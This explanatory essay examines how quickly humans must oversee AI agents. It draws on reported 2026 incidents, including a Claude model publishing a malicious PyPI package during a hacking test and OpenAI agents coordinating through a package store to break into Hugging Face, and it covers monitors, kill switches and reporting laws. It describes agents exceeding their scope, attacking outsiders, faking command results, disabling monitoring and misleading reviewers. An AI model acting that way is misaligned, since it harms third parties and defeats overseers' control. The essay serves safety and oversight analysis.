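Suppose an agent enters a price of $10 for an item that should cost $100. An hour later, 40 customers have bought it, a second agent has used the price in a sales forecast, and a third has ordered more stock because of the forecast. Correcting the price does not fix the orders or the forecast. Restoring the database to its state before the error removes them, but it also removes every unrelated sale made since, and the supplier still has the stock order.

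A cleaner repair has four steps:

1. Find every record that the agent wrote.
2. Find everything that people or programs did after reading those records.
3. Decide which of those later actions to reverse, correct or keep.
4. Make up for effects outside the database, for example by cancelling the stock order or refunding a customer.

If an agent works under a person's name, a log that records only the credential may not distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. Kiro had its operator's permissions, and PocketOS's agent used a credential that Crane had created for something else. The Stack cites such cases to argue that companies need a way to undo one agent's actions without restoring a whole backup.

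The second step needs a log of what each program read, but many systems log only what programs write. The work also grows with delay. If each affected record leads to one more every hour, 100 wrong records become 800 after three hours. By then, rejecting the original source may no longer help, as in the smart-home experiment by Zhan and colleagues.

PocketOS had this problem even though its agent had only deleted data. After Crane restored the three-month-old copy, newer customers were missing from PocketOS's database, but Stripe, which handled their payments, kept billing them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to fix. Railway later recovered the missing records, but PocketOS had been running on the old copy in the meantime, so any new bookings would have had to be merged with the recovered ones.

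### Who should make the repair

Asking an agent to reverse its own mistake can fail, even though the agent is already there and works quickly. Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked, and its next commands destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked for the files back, the agent looked for them in the folder that had never existed.

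An agent that makes a mistake because it misunderstands the system will plan the repair from the same misunderstanding. Replit's agent was similarly wrong about the rollback. Vanlightly therefore recommends recovery tools that do not depend on the agent, with people carrying out some of the steps.

Reliable recovery would also make human review more useful. If only 5% of the 600 daily actions in the earlier example were irreversible, the reviewer would have 30 to check and eight minutes for each. By the same formula, the reviewer would catch 98% of the harmful ones.

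This requires knowing in advance which actions are irreversible, and an agent's judgement of that is unreliable. PocketOS's agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. The system that carries out the command is better placed to enforce the distinction. Railway's system now delays every deletion, whoever requests it.

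## Two agent incidents in package systems, 2026

Two agent mistakes in 2026 spread through shared systems, unlike the deletions at Replit, AWS and PocketOS. A Claude model published a malicious package to the real PyPI, and other machines installed it. At OpenAI, agents left notes for one another in a private package store. Hundreds of agents that found such notes joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

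In both cases, the worst harm came during tests of how well a model can hack. Developers switch off some safeguards in these tests to measure everything the model can do. Safety then depends on keeping the agent away from real systems, which both companies failed to do.

### Claude Mythos 5 and PyPI

Anthropic's test was a capture-the-flag exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a made-up company's computers and retrieve a piece of secret text. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercise.

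According to a document in the exercise, the fictional company's staff would install a certain Python package, but nobody had registered its name on PyPI. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait. Anthropic numbered the model's 1,881 actions in order.

| Action | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 | The model reaches the real internet |
| 60 to 69 | It decides to publish the package |
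| 85 to 560 | It looks for an email address, a phone number and money, so that it can open a PyPI account |
| 1,395 to 1,450 | It publishes the package, and real machines install it |
| 1,456 to 1,560 | It collects credentials and uses them against a real company |
| 1,685 to 1,881 | It prepares a second package until the session times out |

The model settled on its plan in the first 4% of the run and spent most of the session trying to carry it out. Anthropic says the runs in its incidents each took 10 to 34 hours of active work. If the actions came at an even pace, 7 to 24 hours passed between the decision and the first publication. Anyone who read the log once during that time could have stopped the package before it reached any machine.

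There was much less time to respond after publication. Anthropic said in July that the package was public for roughly one hour, and wrote in a longer assessment in September that PyPI removed it within an hour. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically, before anyone at Anthropic knew the package existed.

Fifteen outside systems ran the package. In July Anthropic identified one of them as a security company's scanner. By September it believed all 15 were scanners, which security companies use to install new packages in isolation and look for malware. No ordinary user is known to have installed the package, which is unsurprising because it was new and no real software depended on it. The figure of 15 therefore mainly reflects how closely security companies watch PyPI. An install delay would have protected ordinary users but not these scanners, which are meant to install new packages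 immediately.

One installation caused real harm when a scanner leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to enter the security company's live database. PyPI could remove the package but could not control the model or what it had already collected. No person or monitor at Anthropic intervened before the model's session ran out of time. By then it had published three versions and was working on another package.

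### The review of 23 July

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own records for similar cases on 23 July, and it stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, including the PyPI package. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three affected organisations. The two it had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything.

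The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for up to three months before somebody looked for it and found it in a day.

The search was also incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic had used to select records of runs that might have had internet access missed some. In August, while preparing records for outside investigators, staff found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

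### Anthropic's corrected explanation

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. It argued that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. Early in the run, Claude wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but then concluded that the internet it could see was a simulation.

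In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation. It now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed the task to continue, and says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

Several experiments support the change. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action, one at a time, and they judged 79% to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic also restarted the run just before the model committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real more often, rising from about 11% to 88% of reruns, but it went ahead about as often. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was a live machine on the public internet kept it from uploading the package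 as planned. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns.

Two results bear on when a person should step in. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, and 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Instructions given at the start of a run of 1,881 actions may therefore have little effect by the end.

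Anthropic also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided to publish, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that they might. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when the model published the package. A supervisor who questioned the agent just before publication, when most approval rules would require it, would probably have received a confident but wrong answer.

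These results come from rerunning parts of one record, and in some reruns another model imitated the outside systems, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other tasks. But the direction of the effect is consistent, and Anthropic saw delayed reminders have the same effect in the other two incidents it studied closely.

The September work also weakened Anthropic's cautious suggestion in the July account that more advanced models might behave better. Anthropic had based this on an incident in which its newest model recognised a real company and stopped on its own. When researchers reran the end of that incident's record, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

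### Notes in OpenAI's package store

OpenAI's agents got their software from Artifactory, a private package store made by JFrog. OpenAI ran its own copy so that agents could install packages without contacting public registries. OpenAI intended each agent to work in isolation, but many agents used the same store with the same credentials, and they could write to it as well as read from it.

| Date in 2026 | Days since first note | Event |
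|---|---|---|
| 12 May | 0 | An agent leaves a note asking for a missing file |
| 13 May | 1 | Other agents find such notes and add their own |
| About 26 May | 14 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the notes, and agents on the internet without permission |
| 27 June | 46 | A security alert leads responders to the notes, but they advise that the test need not stop |
| 4 July | 53 | The store fails under the agents' traffic |
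| 7 July | 56 | Hacking tests resume on a rebuilt store |
| 8 July | 57 | Agents open a new message channel |
| 11 to 13 July | 60 to 62 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | 68 | Another alert, after which responders begin to stop the tests |
| 20 July | 69 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion and starts containment |

Agents had written files to the store since at least 20 April, but the note of 12 May is the first known message. The agent that wrote it needed a protein database that OpenAI had not supplied, and reasoned that another agent might have it. The note read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The note itself did no damage, but it showed every later agent that browsed the store that other agents were there and that the store could carry messages.

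Impossible tasks caused much of what followed. ExploitGym, the hacking test OpenAI used in June and July, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents that couldn't solve their task kept looking around until they found the notes.

### Warnings that people saw

The OpenAI team that noticed the messages in late May also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. By then, the notes had helped other agents do the same. The activity continued for another month.

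On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about an unusual network scan. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the store as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like attackers, which partly explains this advice, since an alert about one is not surprising in itself. But passing messages between runs was not part of the test, and the responders knew about the messages.

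A week later, the agents' traffic overloaded the store and it went down, which finally prompted people to act. On 5 July investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of the store. OpenAI took it offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials.

Even then, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. One team had seen it in May, and the on-call responders had seen it in June. The agents were passing discoveries to one another through the store during the 40 days in which OpenAI's staff failed to inform the people who needed to know about the board.

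The oversight delay consisted of about 14 days for detection, about 40 more for the decision, and less than a day for the stop. A faster alarm could have removed only the detection time. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

It is less certain that stopping the run on 27 June would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI shut everything down eight days later and the attack still happened.

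### The restart

On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory, which erased every message. It also removed the shared credentials from new work, blocked the weaknesses it knew the agents had used, and reported one of them to JFrog. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

The best account of the following week is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on it with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The first agents in METR's records started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. By 16:01 the next day, 19 hours later, agents were leaving messages in the rebuilt store by a new method. At about 23:00 another agent, stuck on an impossible task and unaware of those messages, started the board that most of the others eventually used.

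The channel returned so quickly partly because OpenAI had deleted the messages but kept the model that had learned to use them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the start of that model's training to 11 June, when it could read what earlier agents had left. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the model. Agents' unauthorised messages did not become much more common during the run, but serious ones, such as those passing on data the agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply, and training had sometimes rewarded them. The model was thus a leftover copy that deleting the messages could not remove. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on this model, which OpenAI used only for research, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

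METR's counts show how fast the new board grew.

| Time since the first message | Agents that had posted | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 53 | 1,188 |
| 6 hours | 76 | 1,953 |
| About 5 days | About 1,200 | Over 70,000, including files |

The number of agents grew from one to 53 in three hours, doubling about every 31 minutes, a rate similar to Code Red's. Over the next three hours the doubling time lengthened to nearly six hours. The board could attract only agents that were already running and happened to look in the right part of the store, and most of those had presumably found it. Later jumps came when OpenAI launched new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. Holding back the next batch would have slowed the growth, even if nobody had understood what the agents were doing.

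The agents on the board were a small minority of the tens of thousands running ExploitGym tasks that week. They wrote about ten messages a minute on average. One person could not have read them all, but the first few were enough to show that agents that should have been isolated were talking to one another.

### A mistake that the agents shared

Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to generate the correct answer to any ExploitGym task without solving it. They did not think they could use these answers, because they had concluded from the published paper on the test that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended method.

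OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. METR points out that the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the answers they had. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool a scorer that did not exist.

The board helped this mistake spread. The agent that started it passed its findings, including the supposed rule, to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. The newer agent assigned work to others, who passed parts of it on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the newer agent. Some agents probably made the mistake independently, since they could read the same paper, so the board may have reinforced the belief more than spread it. Either way, nobody on the board had reason to doubt what everyone else there took for granted. The agents in AI Village that searched for an invented contact list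 were in much the same position.

The attack on Hugging Face began as part of this search. Agents looked there for records that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them posted working Hugging Face credentials to the board. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July an agent first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's systems, and 26 minutes later live credentials from those systems were also on the board.

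Until then about a fifth of the agents on the board had been working on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents METR looked at that had been there for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in, most within the day. About 700 took part in total. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group. By the early hours of 12 July, less than 13 hours after first running a command on one of Hugging Face's machines, they had administrator access to several of its clusters. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

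### How the attack ended

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 main coordinators. METR does not know why, but it suspects that an outside process shut them down, because the agents had not been expecting to run out of budget together. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack at the time.

Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, about two days after the first data leaked. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts its security alerts had connected several signals and flagged the intrusion. Staff tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run themselves, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the days it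 would normally have taken.

Most of the intrusion took place on a Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response. OpenAI's alert of 27 June and the outage of 4 July also fell on Saturdays, and OpenAI's next alert came on a Sunday. Agents work through weekends, though the timing of these events may be a coincidence.

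Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it happened. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data.

### The alert of 19 July and the leftovers

The agents had also been attacking OpenAI's own research systems. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected to the package store. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later.

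At 14:43, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. At 16:48, an agent created an administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later. OpenAI has since set a 30-minute limit for resolving its most serious alerts. A stop within that time would have come before both events.

One of the models active that day had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. It was a research model with different training, working on a separate test. In a part of the store's cache that any agent could read, it found material that earlier agents had left, probably on 13 July, and used it to regain administrator access. New agents could use this material without repeating the earlier agents' work, even if those agents were no longer running. Deleting the administrator accounts would not have kept agents out as long as the material stayed in the cache.

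Another leftover did no known harm. On 9 July an agent had replaced a trusted software image in the cache with its own. Any test that later requested the image could have received and run the agent's version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials investigators had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its intruder, which is how the two companies discovered they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disabled 311 repositories agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created, blocked the test from running and cut the research environment off from the package store. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work using the family of models responsible. It found one more version still running on 29 July, ten days after the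 alert. OpenAI also delayed the release of Astra, its next model, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

### How reliable the numbers are

METR's count of about 1,200 agents covers only the main board from 8 to 13 July. It excludes the agents that left notes in May and June, and some that used other channels. METR estimates that its records include well over 95% of the messages on the main board that week, so the totals are reasonable minimums for that period.

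METR's account of the agents' motives is less certain. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long, so they relied on AI agents to read most of the material. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had described the behaviour of the agents under investigation too favourably. In at least 7% of the records, agents had faked the results of some of their own commands. All the cases METR found were small tests, but more careful fakes would be harder to find. OpenAI chose the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

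### Comparing the two

| | Package on PyPI | Notes at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| How it spread | Scanners installed it automatically | Agents read the notes and acted on them |
| Reach | 15 systems in about an hour | About 1,200 agents in five days after the restart |
| First notice | Within an hour, by PyPI's systems | After about 14 days, by an OpenAI team |
| End of the spread | Within an hour | After 69 days, with a short break in July |
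| How the developer learned of the outside harm | Its own review, begun on 23 July | Contact with Hugging Face on 20 July |

The faster error did less damage. PyPI had a program that could recognise a malicious package and remove it without human approval, so it did not matter that nobody knew where the package came from. OpenAI had much more time and information, but each warning went to people who had to decide for themselves whether a strange event in a hacking test was serious enough to interrupt the test.

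The notes were also harder to judge than the package. A request for a missing file looks harmless, and OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official messaging tool. The problem with the note of 12 May was that an isolated agent had written it at all, and a simple rule against agents writing to the store could have caught that on the first day.

Neither developer stopped its agents while they were harming outsiders. The Mythos 5 run ended when it reached its time limit, and most of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped for unexplained reasons. Removing a package or revoking a credential limits what an agent can reach, but the agent keeps running and can try something else, as Mythos 5 was doing when its time ran out.

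Both companies have since tested whether newer monitors would have caught the incidents. OpenAI says its current system, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, because those agents wrote openly that they were cheating and that the attack was out of scope. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. But a second set, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI package, because Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet was simulated and the monitors treated this as true.

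## Response times set by laboratories and law, 2026

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI set deadlines for answering alerts about its models. By November it had a system that cuts off a model within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The deadlines in AI laws are for reporting incidents and range from 24 hours to 15 days.

### OpenAI's deadlines

Before July, OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning focused on employees' coding agents, not on research runs like the hacking tests. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was extending the monitoring to training and evaluations of its most advanced models, and described how people should respond:

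1. Security and research staff should hear of concerning activity within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces it. This is a goal, not a guarantee.
2. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Whoever answers can end the run.
3. If the teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
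4. If nobody answers within a short time, software should end the evaluation. In August OpenAI was still building this part.

The third step makes stopping the default. On 27 June the on-call staff let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would need proof of a false alarm to let it run. It is less certain that the rule would have changed that decision, because although the June alert was genuine, responders might have argued that such behaviour was normal in a hacking test. OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, which would cover the message board. The company plans to specify who may pause a run, isolate a system or allow work to resume.

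OpenAI says its August monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. If so, the page would have gone out before 04:38 UTC on 10 July, at least five hours before an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials to the board. A pause within an hour of that page would very probably have prevented the attack.

This estimate was made by people who already knew what the agents had done. It also covers only whether the alarm would have gone off, and responders who get several false alarms a night may not act on a real one.

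### Cutting off the model

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs in which models run across the company's research computers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), from a Chinese news site, explains how it stops one:

1. A monitor finds a problem in a model's reasoning or actions. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitor sends its identification number to Control Room.
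3. The next time the job asks for output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses, and the agent can take no further steps.

The 35-second delay comes from a cache. The software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking them each time, so a stopped job can keep using an old permission until it expires. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

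A response that took the full time allowed at each step would spend 30 minutes notifying people, 30 minutes waiting for their decision and 35 seconds stopping the model, or about 61 minutes after a monitor surfaced the problem. When a monitor pauses the job automatically, only the 35 seconds remain, which is still too slow for a case like the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds. Refusing output also doesn't stop a program the agent has already started on another machine or withdraw a package it has already published.

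Control Room fails closed. If it breaks down, is switched off or is tampered with, the software refuses requests from every job it covers until service returns. Tampering is a realistic worry, because ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. Failing closed also means that one fault in Control Room can halt all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models. That risk is probably acceptable for research. It might not be for a hospital or an airline that depended on the same models, but OpenAI uses separate arrangements for its public products.

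OpenAI has also added automated steps that run before people respond. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four: probes that read a model's internal activity, a second model that reviews the first model's work, an investigative agent, and an automated investigation.

### Anthropic's live and later checks

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a classifier that checks for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so the oversight delay is zero for anything it catches.

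Anthropic previously monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards. It now asks outside testers to monitor every run live when they use its unreleased models without the usual safeguards, and to end any run that goes out of bounds. It also put a version of the classifier into training, with changes meant to keep the model from learning to evade it.

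The later review, unlike the live classifier, would have missed the PyPI package. Anthropic found that the model's written reasoning misled the reviewing model, which flagged about 1% of the actions in that run when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

Hiding the reasoning from the reviewer doesn't always work, though. In another incident, the commands and their results alone did not trigger a flag, and the reviewer raised the alarm only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning. A laboratory may therefore need one reviewer that reads the reasoning and another that does not, and must then decide what to do when they disagree.

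Blocking an action is also weaker than ending the task, because the agent keeps running. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier checks each proposed action and refuses dangerous ones. The classifier would have refused 66% of the actions in the PyPI run. In a small number of reruns, the model often responded to a refusal by trying something similar. Anthropic thinks the classifier would generally still have stopped the model, partly because three refusals in a row trigger a question to the user. In the run by Anthropic's internal research model, the same classifier would have refused only 7% of actions, perhaps because the classifier's instructions tell it to allow hacking exercises.

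### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it while it runs and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Neither article specifies how quickly the stop must work.

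Many agents fall outside these duties anyway. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, because the classification depends on the intended use. An agent that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure could qualify, but one that writes and publishes software packages usually would not. The EU has also postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

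Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, including reporting serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines in days for these reports.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face would not qualify on that ground. The attack might qualify under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

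| Rule | Clock starts when | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: cut off the model | Someone or something decides to stop it | 35 seconds |
| OpenAI: notify staff | A monitor surfaces the activity | 30 minutes (goal) |
| OpenAI: pause unless the alert is false | Staff are paged | 30 minutes |
| SB 53: imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers it | 24 hours |
| SB 53: other critical safety incidents | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days |
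| AI Act, high-risk systems: serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider becomes aware | 2 days |
| AI Act, high-risk systems: a death | The provider becomes aware | 10 days |
| AI Act, high-risk systems: most other serious incidents | The provider becomes aware | 15 days |
| EU code for general-purpose models: serious cybersecurity breach | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 5 days |

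No reporting deadline in the table is short enough to contain an error that spreads in minutes. Code Red infected most of its victims in under 14 hours, so even a report due within 24 hours could have arrived after most of the infections. The deadlines also run only from when the company learns of the incident, and OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach a week late. Shorter deadlines would not help much, because the authority that receives the report cannot stop the agent. The organisations that could act, such as a package registry or a cloud provider, need to be warned directly.

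Reports give an authority a dated account that it can later compare with the company's records. They can also lead other companies to check their own systems, as OpenAI's public disclosure led Anthropic to do. A confidential report would not have had that effect unless the authority had passed it on. SB 53 provides for anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027, which is slow for alerting other companies.

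Gardhouse and colleagues object that the AI Act was written for systems whose risks stay fairly stable after release. They consider its oversight rules a poor fit for agents meant to work largely without human involvement, and argue that occasional checks don't equip regulators to step in when an agent goes wrong.

### Agents on call

If people are too slow, software could respond first, as the engineer Boris Tane argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026). Software companies keep an engineer "on call" at all hours to answer alerts, and Tane thinks this arrangement exists to ration human attention. Because waking someone is disruptive, companies set their alarms to go off only when a problem is already serious. An agent has more attention to spare, so it could run thousands of checks where a team now runs fifty, and investigate an error rate that is acceptable but unusual.

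In Tane's scheme, an agent examines every alert and closes the false ones with an explanation. For real ones, it tests several possible causes at once, then either fixes the problem or proposes a change for an engineer to approve. It pages a person only for new problems it cannot solve, and includes the evidence it has collected. Similar agents would examine each change before release. Tane has a commercial interest in this idea because he is building a company on it, but he suggests a cautious first step in which a team picks its noisiest alert, gives an agent read-only access, and compares its conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks.

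Some evidence supports the case for speed. Claude is the first responder when Anthropic's systems for testing and building software fail. According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, the median wait for Claude's first analysis is 14 minutes from the opening of an incident, and at its quickest Claude has identified the cause within 4. Cloudflare's engineers needed more than two hours to find the cause of their November 2025 outage. The comparison is loose because Cloudflare's failure was unusually confusing and, as Anthropic acknowledges, Claude's first analysis is sometimes wrong. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Claude.

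Lorin Hochstein, who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, replied to Tane's post the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He expects agents on call to succeed in many cases, but worries about complicated incidents in which an agent does not recognise its limits, tries a repair and makes things worse. People then arrive late to a system that was already too complicated for the agent and that the agent has since changed. They may even have to fight agents that keep trying to repair it.

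Hochstein reasons that a controller must be complex to handle many different situations, but that complexity makes it harder for people to predict. He cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which automatic software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. AI agents may be even harder to predict. Hochstein points to OpenAI's agents, which used previously unknown security flaws to finish a test, something no reasonable colleague would do.

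Hochstein predicts this kind of failure in on-call agents but doesn't document a case of it. Simpler automation did something similar during Amazon's October 2025 outage, when an automatic system removed healthy capacity until engineers turned it off.

The disagreement is about whether an agent can tell when it can't handle a problem. Tane's plan requires that ability, and the record so far is discouraging. PocketOS's agent guessed that its deletion would affect only a test environment, and Mythos 5 grew more confident in its mistake as the run went on. However, neither was working as an incident responder or had the detailed instructions that Anthropic's on-call agent reads before each investigation.

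Under those instructions, Claude adds the lessons of each incident to a shared file and reads the file at the start of the next one. If it records a wrong cause, every later investigation starts from that mistake until somebody corrects the file.

### False alarms

An automated responder will sometimes act on a false alarm. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 jobs a day, of which 10 are dangerous. It catches 9 of these and wrongly flags one harmless job in 1,000, which gives about 100 false alarms. Only 9 of the 109 alarms, or 8%, are real.

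Let $q$ be the share of alarms that are real, $H$ the harm avoided by acting at once instead of waiting for a person, and $C$ the cost of stopping something needlessly. Acting automatically is better if

$$qH > (1-q)C.$$

With these invented numbers, $H$ must be more than 11 times $C$. Automatically pausing a test that can resume an hour later does little harm, so it is easy to justify. Shutting down a payment system on an 8% chance that the alarm is real is hard to justify unless the danger is extreme. If a second check removes 95 of the 100 false alarms and keeps every real one, $H$ needs to be only a little over half of $C$, though the check takes time.

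During its hacking tests, Anthropic does not run Claude Code's auto-mode classifier or the classifiers that block hacking requests, because they would flag too much of the legitimate work. Its new live classifier looks for a narrower set of behaviours.

The problem remains when people make the decision. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which kept the tasks in use longer.

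### Letting software act within limits

In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe how Google's reliability engineers use AI, and warn that an agent's mistake in a live system can spread faster and further than a person's. Google's agent, AI Operator, investigates alerts and chooses a remedy. It can carry out the remedy alone for minor incidents, but a person must approve it first for critical operations.

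AI Operator cannot change live systems directly. It sends each request to a separate safety program, which does the following:

1. It simulates the action to predict its effects.
2. It checks that the action relates to an open incident and does not clash with another action already under way.
3. If the risk looks unusually high, it withdraws the agent's permission to act alone and asks a person.
4. After the action, it checks whether the remedy worked.

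The program also limits how much agents can change and how quickly. Engineers have a "Red Button" that pauses every agent's actions at once. Google wants underlying tools that cannot take down the whole service, whether a person or an agent gives the command. These safeguards address Hochstein's worry more directly than a better model would, because they limit the damage even when the diagnosis is wrong.

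AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe one in which it misdiagnosed the cause and failed to fix the problem, but they give no overall error rate. The time savings they report come from tools that help people investigate. Suggesting a likely cause to the engineer cut the average time to contain an incident by 10%, and dashboards that gather the relevant evidence cut it by about 44% for the incidents they support. Much of the gain in speed is therefore possible without letting an agent change anything.

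Automatic repair may also get harder as agents write more code. The usual remedy for a bad release is to restore the previous version. If agents have made dozens of other changes since that version, restoring it also removes them, including any security fixes. Google's answer is to put new features behind individual switches, so that engineers can turn off one without affecting the rest, and to have AI write corrections quickly. Both would add more rapid changes, and a switch can also cause an outage, as one did at Cloudflare in December 2025.

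Google and its critics also disagree about whether engineers should practise manual repair. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that artificially preserving manual repair skills is counterproductive, and want engineers to design the limits on agents instead. Mitchell and colleagues recommend practising those skills regularly. Hochstein's scenario is a reason for practice, because the engineers who press the Red Button must then repair, by hand, a system that agents normally run.

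## Calculating how fast oversight must be

The incidents described so far provide enough timings to estimate how long an operator can take to respond. The table compares ten of these incidents. "Steady rate" means that one program kept repeating a harmful action, so the damage grew in proportion to the delay, as it does with a pull.

| Incident | Pattern | Spread time | Detection time | Time to stop | Leftover harm | First to notice |
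|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | Self-copying | 90% in 10 min | Unknown | Many sites filtering within 1 h | At least 75,000 infected machines | Unknown |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Steady rate | 4 million trades in 45 min | 89 min before the first bad trade | 45 min | Over $460 million lost | Machine (unread emails) |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Push | Unknown | Unknown | 78 min | 10 days until 99% were online | Unknown |
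| Google, June 2025 | Push | Seconds | Within 2 min | 40 min | Up to 2 h more in the largest regions | Unknown |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Push | Unknown | 3 min | 2 h 56 min | Nearly 3 h more to full recovery | Machine |
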